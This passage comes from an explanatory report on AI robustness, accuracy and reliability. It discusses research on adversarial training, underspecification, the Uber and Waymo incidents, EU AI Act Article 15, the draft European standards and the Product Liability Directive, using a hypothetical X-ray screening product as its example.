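Yang and colleagues reply that real photographs don't resemble this task. They studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where a typical attack may change each brightness value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two training photographs from different categories differed by at least 0.21 in at least one brightness value, so attacks of this size can't turn a cat photograph and a dog photograph into the same image. They prove that when categories are this far apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly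 robust by assigning each image to the category that contains the nearest possible image.

This proves that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it, because building it would require knowing every possible image in each category. The evidence also comes from four curated collections, and Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. Their reply is persuasive for cats and dogs but less so for X-rays, because if a faint tumour looks almost the same as healthy tissue, the categories may be too close together or even overlap.

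Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. They improved some of these methods with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. On photographs of house numbers, one attack-resistant model trained with dropout scored 95.2% on ordinary images and 55% under attack, while an ordinary model scored 96.7% and less than 2%. On CIFAR-10, however, the best attack-resistant models remained about seven points less accurate than ordinary ones.

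Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, instead attribute the tradeoff to models learning from too few examples. They show that even correctly labelled extra examples can make a model less accurate. Suppose a model has to learn the weights of two measurements, and the true weights are 4 and 0. Without relevant data, it sets both to 0, so the second is correct. An extra example then shows only that the weights add up to 4. The training method favours small weights, so it sets both to 2. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second is wrong. If the second measurement has more than three times the variance of the first, the model's overall error increases.

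Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is *robust self-training*. An ordinary model assigns labels to extra, unlabelled images, and a second model learns to give the same labels even when the images are altered. The researchers prove that this avoids any loss of accuracy in a simple linear problem without noise. On CIFAR-10, it gave better accuracy and robustness than adversarial training alone. Yang and colleagues tried a version without the extra images, but it did not close the accuracy gap with ordinary models.

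The two teams also found different effects of training set size. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy with few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it with many. Neither trend shows what would happen with unlimited data.

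A recent proof supports the view that accuracy and robustness are compatible. A classifier with two categories draws a boundary through the space of possible inputs. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) considers classifiers whose boundary can take any shape. If the data are smooth enough, the boundary that best resists small attacks is close to the most accurate one. For attacks of size ε, the distance between them is at most a constant multiple of √ε, or of ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth.

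However, moving the boundary a small distance can cause many errors if many cases lie close to it. The proof for finite data also requires an enormous number of examples. With a middle value from the paper's range, the number grows like ε to the power −2d, where d is the number of values in an input. For inputs with ten values and ε = 0.1, that is about 10²⁰ examples, and a small X-ray has tens of thousands of values. The paper presents Tsipras and colleagues' result as one about simple linear classifiers, but their bound covers every classifier. The two proofs are still compatible because the invented task's strong clue jumps between +1 and −1, so the task doesn't meet the smoothness conditions.

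In practice, robustness still reduces accuracy considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 attack-resistant image classifiers from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the attack-resistant models scored between 3.5 and 17.5 points lower on average, depending on the set of images and the type of attack. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half the comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one, but all 30 ImageNet models had exact matches, and they scored 8.5 points lower on average.

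A small gain in robustness can also come with a much larger loss of accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a test in which using a stronger attack during training cut a classifier's ordinary accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%, but raised its accuracy under attack only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

The training methods used so far do trade accuracy for robustness, but nobody has shown that this trade-off is unavoidable for ordinary photographs. Whether a buyer should accept the lower accuracy depends partly on how common attacks are. One of Yang and colleagues' attack-resistant models scored 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 48.6% under attack, compared with 93.8% and 0% for the ordinary model. The resistant model would give more correct answers overall only if attackers altered more than about 16% of the images. It could still be the better choice at a lower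 share if attackers chose the cases where errors do the most harm.

### Models with the same score that fail differently

Two models can also have the same accuracy and differ in robustness purely by chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same photographs and settings, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

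D'Amour and colleagues call the cause *underspecification*. Many different models fit the training data and do equally well on the test, so small chance differences in training determine which one the developer gets. One of their simpler examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days and a β of 0.7 per day with a D of 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so both fit the early data. But under the standard equations, about 30% of the population would be ill at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

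Underspecification differs from a fault that all the copies share. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any accurate model would tend to use them, and developers would need different data to fix the fault. With underspecification, some copies may already behave well, and the developer needs a test that identifies them.

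The eye-screening model shows how this can affect patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUROC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, and results from small samples vary more by chance. But a statistical check suggested that sample size alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

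More training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the photograph tests with a larger model first trained on 300 million images. Its accuracy averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, and its copies differed less. But on photographs with very low contrast, the standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was still 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

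Evidence of robustness therefore applies to one trained model, not to the procedure that produced it. If the X-ray supplier retrains its model and gets the same sensitivity on the old images, the hospital still needs a new test on the new scanner. The supplier could train ten copies and keep the one that does best on that scanner. It should then test that copy on fresh images, because its top score is likely to be partly luck. The other nine wouldn't necessarily make good backups, since even models from different companies often share their errors. D'Amour and colleagues also suggest that choosing better-behaved models needn't reduce ordinary accuracy.

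### Why reliability does not guarantee safety

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that neither reliability nor safety guarantees the other. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses, such as deaths and injuries. Accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the specification may be wrong or the components may interact in a way that nobody foresaw.

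One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. Its designers had told the programmers that if anything went wrong at the plant, the software should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The software had just added a catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified, and a more reliable computer would have done the same. The flow of cooling water stayed low, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

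An unreliable system can also be safe. If the X-ray software stops twice a night but clearly alerts the radiologists, and they have time to read every image themselves, the outages are inconvenient but don't cause tumours to be missed.

Failure rates also don't measure how serious each failure is. Suppose two versions of the X-ray software each make ten errors in 1,000 images. One flags ten healthy patients, who then need a second look, and the other misses ten tumours. The second version is far more dangerous, despite having the same error rate. Engineers can account for this by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by a measure of its harm and adding up the results. But the total can be low even when a rare failure would be disastrous, which is why the Princeton study reports safety separately from its reliability score.

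Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a system on its worst result rather than its average. GPT-4 disclosed email addresses at an average rate of 45% across three tests, but its grade depends on the 84% rate in the hardest one. They also set severity thresholds according to the harm. Revealing personal data from training receives the highest severity from a rate of 30%, while the threshold for revealing data that a user has just entered is 60%, because the user at least knows that the model has it. These thresholds are the firm's own first estimates. Grading by the worst result also penalises suppliers that test more thoroughly, because a longer search tends to find something worse. Two grades are therefore comparable only if the tests were equally demanding.

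A system can also be trained for the wrong goal. The hospital wants software that finds ill patients, but the supplier trains it to predict which images radiologists labelled suspicious. If those radiologists regularly overlooked one kind of tumour, the software will learn to overlook it too and still score well against their labels. Making the software more robust would only ensure that it overlooked these tumours on every scanner. To find the mistake, the hospital must compare the software's flags with something other than the labels, such as biopsies or later diagnoses.

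### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and a human operator sat behind the wheel.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It also criticises Uber's safety procedures and supervision. The board's reconstruction of the last few seconds before the collision shows several other failures.

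The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reported. At 40 miles an hour, that is about 100 metres away, several times the distance a car needs to stop. But the software kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it discarded its record of her movement each time, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

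The software recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 21 metres away. Hard braking at that point might not have stopped the car in time, but would have slowed it considerably. But Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these functions were known to behave erratically. They had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The system planned only a gradual slowdown, and alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact.

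| Failure | Property |
|---|---|
| The software labelled a pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else | Accuracy |
| The label kept changing as she crossed | Robustness, if changes in the car's view of her caused the changes of label |
| The emergency braking behaved erratically | Reliability |
| With emergency braking disabled, the only protection was an operator who was not watching | Resilience, because the fallback did not work |
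| The software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk | None of the five, because the specification was wrong |
| Uber had no formal safety plan | None of the five, because this was a failure of management |

Some of these classifications are debatable. People jaywalk every day, so a specification that leaves them out is wrong before anyone tests the software. An engineer could still call the jaywalking failure a lack of robustness, since a pedestrian outside a crosswalk is a change from the expected conditions. KPBS (2019) reported the board's finding that the braking system was likewise "not designed to avoid an imminent collision".

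Disabling the emergency braking clearly illustrates Leveson's distinction. A car that brakes for no reason is unreliable and can endanger the traffic behind it. Uber solved that problem by removing the car's last protection against a real emergency. Safety then depended on the operator, who was watching a video on her phone. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier.

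Uber told the board that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Even if that is true, it concerns one crash that Uber's engineers had already studied. The result suggests that they fixed the known fault, but it is weak evidence that the car would cope with other pedestrians who behave unexpectedly.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

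American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Waymo after a media report that one of its driverless cars had failed to stop for one. According to CBT News, Texas officials had reported 19 such cases between the start of the school year and early December 2025. In one case, according to an Austin school district letter quoted by Government Technology, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student was still in the road.

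NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, but set off again before it had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. The cars therefore didn't simply fail to notice the buses. Stopped school buses are also common on American streets, so the fault was one of reliability on a specific, routine task, and every car with the same software could repeat it.

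Waymo updated the software of 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. Austin officials reported at least three more incidents after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). The school district counted five violations in November and another on 1 December, though some of the November cases may have happened before the update. The NTSB then began its own investigation, which covers an incident on 12 January 2026 and similar ones in Austin. Education Week (2026) reported that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025.

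Over the same period, Waymo advertised an excellent average safety record. When it announced the recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also cites company figures of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries.

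These claims could all be true despite the violations. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so a few dozen violations would hardly affect an average per mile. Injury statistics also leave out illegal passes that hurt no one. A more useful measure is the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally. If Waymo's cars in Texas encountered 2,000 stopped buses that term, 19 violations would be about 1%, but if they encountered only 200, the share would be nearly 10%. Without the number of encounters, nobody can compare the cars with human drivers on this task.

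The same number is needed to judge a repair. Supporting a claim that the updated cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 requires about 3,000 encounters without a violation, and a few violation-free weeks in one city might not include that many.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. This would make the service less available but would prevent the known violations at those places and times. But human drivers might replace the missing cars, and if Waymo's pedestrian figures also hold near schools, children could be more likely to be hit. The company's overall average isn't enough to decide this, because traffic around schools at those times is very different from traffic in the rest of the city. The district would need injury rates for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on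 those streets at those times, and how often each passes stopped school buses.

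## What the EU AI Act requires and how compliance is to be measured

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires some of these properties. Its strictest product requirements apply to *high-risk AI systems*. These include AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. They also include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as deciding university admissions or assessing creditworthiness. The X-ray software would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device.

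The EU postponed these requirements through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They apply mainly to the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 99, a provider that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

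### The five paragraphs of Article 15

Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives its text, which contains no numerical thresholds.

Under Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate" level, and its performance on all three counts must stay consistent for its whole lifecycle. The Act doesn't define "consistent" or "lifecycle". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck, suggests that low variance in a measure such as accuracy could count as consistent performance.

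Variance alone would be a poor test. If the X-ray software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 82% over five months, in steps of two points, its variance would be the same as if it had risen from 82% to 90%. A regulator would do better to check whether performance stays above a stated minimum.

**Paragraph 2** is addressed to the European Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement.

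**Paragraph 3** requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Providers choose the metrics, and could choose ones that hide a serious loss of performance. If new equipment halved the sensitivity of the screening test described earlier, the test would miss 45 more ill people, but the share of people it classified correctly would fall by less than half a percentage point. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, offers some protection by requiring accuracy figures for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used, as well as an overall figure.

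**Paragraph 4** requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Providers may use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 75 Resilience of high-risk AI systems*, one of the Act's introductory notes, gives an example of what such a plan might include: a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when the system detects certain anomalies or is working outside predetermined boundaries. Recitals aren't strictly binding, but EU courts give them a lot of weight. X-ray software that rejects images from an unapproved scanner could therefore help its supplier comply, even though the hospital gets no answer for those images.

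The same paragraph covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the X-ray software learns from biopsy results, but doctors biopsy only patients whose images it has flagged. If it misses 60 of 100 faint tumours, those 60 patients get no biopsy, and their images may enter the next round of training as healthy. The software would then learn to miss more tumours of this kind.

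Systems that don't learn after sale can also have feedback loops. For example, loan applicants may discover which details raise their score and change their applications, so the model receives data unlike its training data. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may still have to address such a loop under paragraph 1 if it reduces accuracy.

**Paragraph 5** requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised people who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components that go into a model), adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

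The Act treats these as weaknesses specific to AI but doesn't explain how to recognise others. Nolte and colleagues propose asking whether a weakness would disappear if fixed rules written by people replaced the model. Fixed rules wouldn't stop a thief from using a stolen password to swap patients' X-rays, so that weakness isn't specific to AI. But they would remove the problem if a faint pattern on an image misleads only the model.

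### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues interpret robustness in Article 15 as protection against unintentional causes and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate ones. Earlier, the Expert Group's 2019 guidelines had treated resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, and a 2020 Commission white paper had put it under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's first draft of the Act in 2021 was the first of these documents to move it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act still includes resistance to attempts to alter a system under technical robustness, as in the earlier documents.

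The division also conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which covers accidental as well as deliberate threats. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a system certified under the 2019 law meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Nolte and colleagues worry that this will create confusion about which definition applies. The practical effect may be small because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the presumption extends only to requirements that the certificate covers.

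A bigger practical problem is that the same fault can fall under either paragraph. A dark stripe across an X-ray belongs under paragraph 4 if a detector is failing and under paragraph 5 if somebody added it to mislead the model. The supplier may not know which has happened, so it needs to test for both. Buyers also need to be careful, because a supplier that calls its software "robust" in the Act's sense is claiming nothing about attacks, although many computer scientists would assume otherwise.

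### How robust is robust enough

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 1 as a general principle that paragraph 4 makes more specific, so that an appropriate level of robustness means as resilient as possible.

Taken literally, this would be a duty without an end, because the X-ray supplier could always add another backup server.

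Nolte and colleagues avoid this result by reading Article 15 together with Articles 8 and 9. Under Article 8, compliance takes account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows providers to balance requirements and leave an acceptable level of risk. With those limits, however, "as resilient as possible" means nearly the same as "appropriate". The stronger phrase may still affect what a provider has to justify. A provider that left out a well-known and affordable safeguard would need a reason, such as a loss of accuracy, and couldn't just declare the software good enough.

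They also infer that the Act is stricter about robustness than about cybersecurity, since it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults, while paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" to attacks. The wording could equally support the opposite view, because "as possible" exempts providers from what can't be done and "resilient" alone does not. They argue more convincingly that it is reasonable to expect more of providers on robustness, because providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over what attackers will try next.

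### Why testing the model is not enough

Article 15 applies to AI systems, but much robustness research tests models alone. Suppose the X-ray model catches 90% of tumours in correctly cropped images from the new scanner. If the cropping software works on 98% of images and the radiologist's screen displays 99% of flags, the system catches only about 87% of tumours (0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99), assuming these failures are independent and the model misses every tumour in a badly cropped image. The figure could be much lower for tumours near the edge of the lung, which bad cropping is more likely to cut off.

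Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component individually and then combine the results. Providers also need to test the complete system under realistic conditions, because components can each work as specified and still cause an accident together, as in Leveson's chemical reactor example.

A poor test result for the model doesn't prove a breach either. If the model can't read images from the new scanner, but the system recognises them and sends them straight to a radiologist, the provider may have met its duty through the kind of fail-safe plan that paragraph 4 allows. That depends on whether the radiologists can handle the extra images, which can't be determined by testing the model.

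### What the Act leaves undefined

Article 15 directly names only two of the five properties. The Act defines none of the five, though it defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

| Property | Use in Article 15 | Closest duty in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Named | Reach an appropriate level and declare it, with the metrics |
| Robustness | Named | Reach an appropriate level; be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
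| Reliability | Not named | Perform consistently throughout the lifecycle |
| Resilience | Only as the adjective "resilient", for both faults and attacks | Withstand faults, possibly with backup or fail-safe plans; detect and respond to attacks |
| Reproducibility | Not named | Keep technical documentation and logs |

The duty of consistent performance covers only part of reliability, because it doesn't require a provider to publish a failure rate or a period of failure-free operation. The X-ray supplier could declare a sensitivity of 90% without telling the hospital how often the software crashes.

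The documentation duties partly support reproducibility. Annex IV requires a description of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and test reports signed and dated by the responsible people. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. Authorities can also demand access to the training and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. A regulator could therefore repeat a provider's test in many cases. A hospital using the system cannot demand this access and depends on the instructions for use.

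Reproducing an individual failure is harder. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace situations that create risks. Except for certain biometric systems, the Act doesn't list what each record must contain. A log might show that the X-ray software cleared an image at 2:14 a.m. without preserving the image, random seed or software settings that engineers would need to repeat the result. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, of at least six months. If a missed tumour came to light a year later, a log kept for only six months would no longer exist.

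A European standard could specify these records more precisely. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft on logging, went out for public comment on 28 May 2026.

### The standard that changed its subject

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, systems that meet it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Providers can use other methods, but they must then show that those methods meet the Act's requirements. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are preparing the standards at the Commission's request. The original deadline was 30 April 2025.

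The request lists accuracy and robustness separately, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21 prEN AI*, but CEN and CENELEC planned to cover both in one document, prEN 18229-2. An early description in *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, included plans for general requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to particular uses.

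CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up work on the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. By February 2026, the draft on accuracy and robustness seemed close to public comment. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported that month that the final working-group version was about to go to the Commission for review.

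By July, the number prEN 18229-2 had been reassigned to transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists it under that subject and includes no part on accuracy or robustness among the major standards under development. On 4 August, accuracy and robustness became separate projects, Part 4 and Part 5 of the same series, according to DIN's pages, including the one on robustness. Someone who looks up the old number could easily be misled, because DIN still lists the Part 2 draft under the title "Accuracy and robustness", with a publication date of January 2027, although the abstract describes a document on transparency.

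Little is public about what the new parts will require. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations in any sector, but gives no metric, test method or threshold. A separate draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), covers resistance to attack and reached public comment in May. A provider that follows only the future robustness standard may therefore fail to test its system against adversarial examples.

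The new projects began 16 months before the first group of high-risk systems must comply. The working group may be able to reuse the text it had finished by February. A setback needn't take years to overcome. ETUC reported that a draft on quality management failed to win enough votes in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, yet Portail Qualité listed the finished standard as published by July. If the robustness standard is late, the Commission can issue its own technical specifications under Article 41, but the legal duty applies even without either.

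### Common rules or rules for each use

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general standard can't give providers enough information about robustness. They compare two similar medical software systems that use neural networks to detect disease in images. One team tested a system for detecting kidney cancer against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. Another team trained a system for detecting signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams compared AUROC before and after the change in input, but neither test would have revealed the weakness that the other team was looking for.

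Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose several layers of guidance. A general standard would set the vocabulary and principles, and standards for each field would list the relevant changes and suitable tests. European standards bodies would maintain a public collection of recommended methods, and providers could contribute their experience. The collection would stay more up to date than a fixed standard, but providers would have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass.

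The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific rules added only where strictly necessary. Common rules are easier to maintain, make it harder for a supplier to pick an easy test, and help regulators compare products. Tamponi and colleagues object that it is hardly feasible for the same rules to be both general and clear enough for each use, as the Centre expects.

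A common numerical threshold would work badly because a five-point drop in accuracy might be trivial in one use and cause deaths in another.

But a standard can require the same procedure of every provider without setting the same minimum performance for all of them. It could require each provider to state a minimum for each expected change, justify it by the possible harm, and show with 95% confidence that the system exceeds it. Suppose the X-ray supplier sets a minimum sensitivity of 85% on the new scanner. Catching 180 of 200 tumours would pass, but catching 45 of 50 would not. Both rates are 90%, but the smaller sample gives a less certain estimate. Experts in each field would still have to decide which changes matter and what minimum is acceptable, so some of the detail that Tamponi and colleagues ask for seems unavoidable.

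### What a provider would document in Spain

Until the standards are ready, national guidance is one of the few practical aids. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a guide to robustness based on a pilot programme with companies (AESIA, 2025). The guide isn't legally binding, and its December 2025 revision still names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness.

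According to the guide, providers should document their robustness metrics and thresholds, how they obtained the results and how to interpret them. One of its examples is software that identifies false reports. The most serious error is to label a genuine report as false. Changing a few words in a report shouldn't change its classification. To test this, the provider selects equal numbers of genuine and false reports, then makes versions of them by replacing a random 5% of the words (15 in a 300-word report) with others from a broad list of Spanish words.

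This test is easy to repeat, but a replacement may change which classification is correct, for example if "stole" becomes "borrowed". The provider should therefore have people check a sample of the altered reports, as Romanou and colleagues did with their reworded questions. Random replacements also differ from the misspellings, dialects and translated statements that the software would process in practice, so the provider would need to test those separately.

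The provider should also report separately how often genuine complaints are labelled false and how often false ones are labelled genuine. Suppose it tests 500 genuine and 500 false complaints, and 30 classifications change. The overall rate is 3% whichever kind of error they are. But if all 30 are genuine complaints that the software now labels false, 6% of people with genuine complaints could be denied a proper investigation because of a few words.

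A useful record would include the guide's test, the four parts of a robustness claim, and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The entries below, including the 1% limit, are illustrative.

| What to document | Possible entry for the software that detects false reports |
|---|---|
| System | The complete system, with version numbers for the model and the software that prepares the text |
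| Behaviour | Genuine reports that the system classified correctly keep that classification |
| Changes | Random replacement of 5% of the words, from a named word list |
| Acceptance criterion | Fewer than 1% of these reports become "false", with 95% confidence |
| Materials for repeating the test | The selected reports, word list, random seed, altered texts and signed results |

With 300 genuine reports, the provider could meet this criterion only if none of the classifications changed. Even then, the evidence would cover only this type of change. AESIA describes a similar limit on local robustness tests. If a classifier still recognises a car after the photograph is rotated by 5 degrees, the result applies only to that photograph. The agency recommends making such tests as extensive as possible, but the provider must still choose which reports to include and justify that choice to a regulator.

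## Who is liable when an AI system fails

The AI Act lets regulators fine a provider, but it does not entitle a patient whose tumour the X-ray software missed to compensation. She has to rely on liability law, and what she must prove depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of law | Who usually brings the claim | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability (negligence) | The injured person | The defendant owed a duty of care, was careless and so caused the damage |
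| Strict product liability | The injured person | The product was defective, and the defect caused the damage |
| Contract | The buyer | The supplier broke a promise in the contract, and the buyer lost by it |
| Misleading advertising | Often a public authority | A claim about the product was misleading or lacked adequate evidence |

A hospital might be negligent if it replaced its scanner and never checked whether the software could read the new scanner's images. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can't defend itself by showing it was careful, because the court judges the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct.

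Contract law rarely helps the patient, who bought nothing from the supplier, but it can help the hospital before anyone is hurt. A supplier that promises a sensitivity of 85% on the new scanner has broken its contract if a fair test shows 75%, but the hospital may have nothing to enforce if the supplier promised only that the software is "robust".

### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

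The EU has had strict product liability since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 rules and expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

The directive's original text covered only products that reached the market after 9 December, and the old rules continue only for products from before that date. Neither law would have covered a product that reached the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap.

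Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, X-ray software is a product whether it runs on the hospital's own computers or the supplier provides it over the internet. Under its recitals, the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into something it sells can be liable for the software's defects.

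Information isn't a product, so a supplier might argue that a wrong flag is only wrong information, like an error in a medical e-book. This argument looks weak for X-ray software, because the patient is complaining about the program that produced the flag. It may be stronger for a chatbot that repeats bad advice from a website.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. Someone who has suffered only a discriminatory loan decision or a lost refund has to use other laws.

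A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the individual patient hoped for. It also considers the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning, the safety rules that apply and, if the product is meant to prevent damage, any failure to do so. The recitals use a smoke alarm as an example of such a product. X-ray software is similar because both are most dangerous when they fail to give a warning.

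Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new Directive removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control, including software it can still update. The X-ray supplier is therefore liable for damage from a faulty update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Under the recitals, however, it should not be liable if the hospital fails to install a safety update. Releasing a better version doesn't in itself prove that the previous one was defective, so a supplier can repair its software without admitting liability.

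If an update changes a product substantially, the modified version counts as a new product. Software first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a large enough update, or after its own learning has changed it substantially.

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. *Transposition Time Updates*, from the international law firm CMS, reported the first national adoption at the start of 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany*, the German parliament held its first reading of a bill on 4 March, and the new law is due to take effect on the deadline. Austria had not adopted its law as of May, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). A directive generally binds governments and not private companies, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to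 rely on its old law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### One missed tumour under the Directive

Suppose the supplier puts its X-ray software on the EU market in September 2028, when the AI Act's requirements already apply to medical devices, and declares a sensitivity of 90%. The hospital buys the grainier scanner in 2029. Soon afterwards, the software clears an image of a patient called Anna, and a hurried radiologist agrees. Nine months later, another doctor finds a tumour that is visible on the original image. It has spread, so Anna needs treatment that she might have avoided, and she sues the supplier.

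She normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Her worsened illness and lost income qualify as damage, and national law determines whether she can also claim for pain and suffering. Proving the defect and the causal link depends heavily on how the software behaves and what the supplier knew about it.

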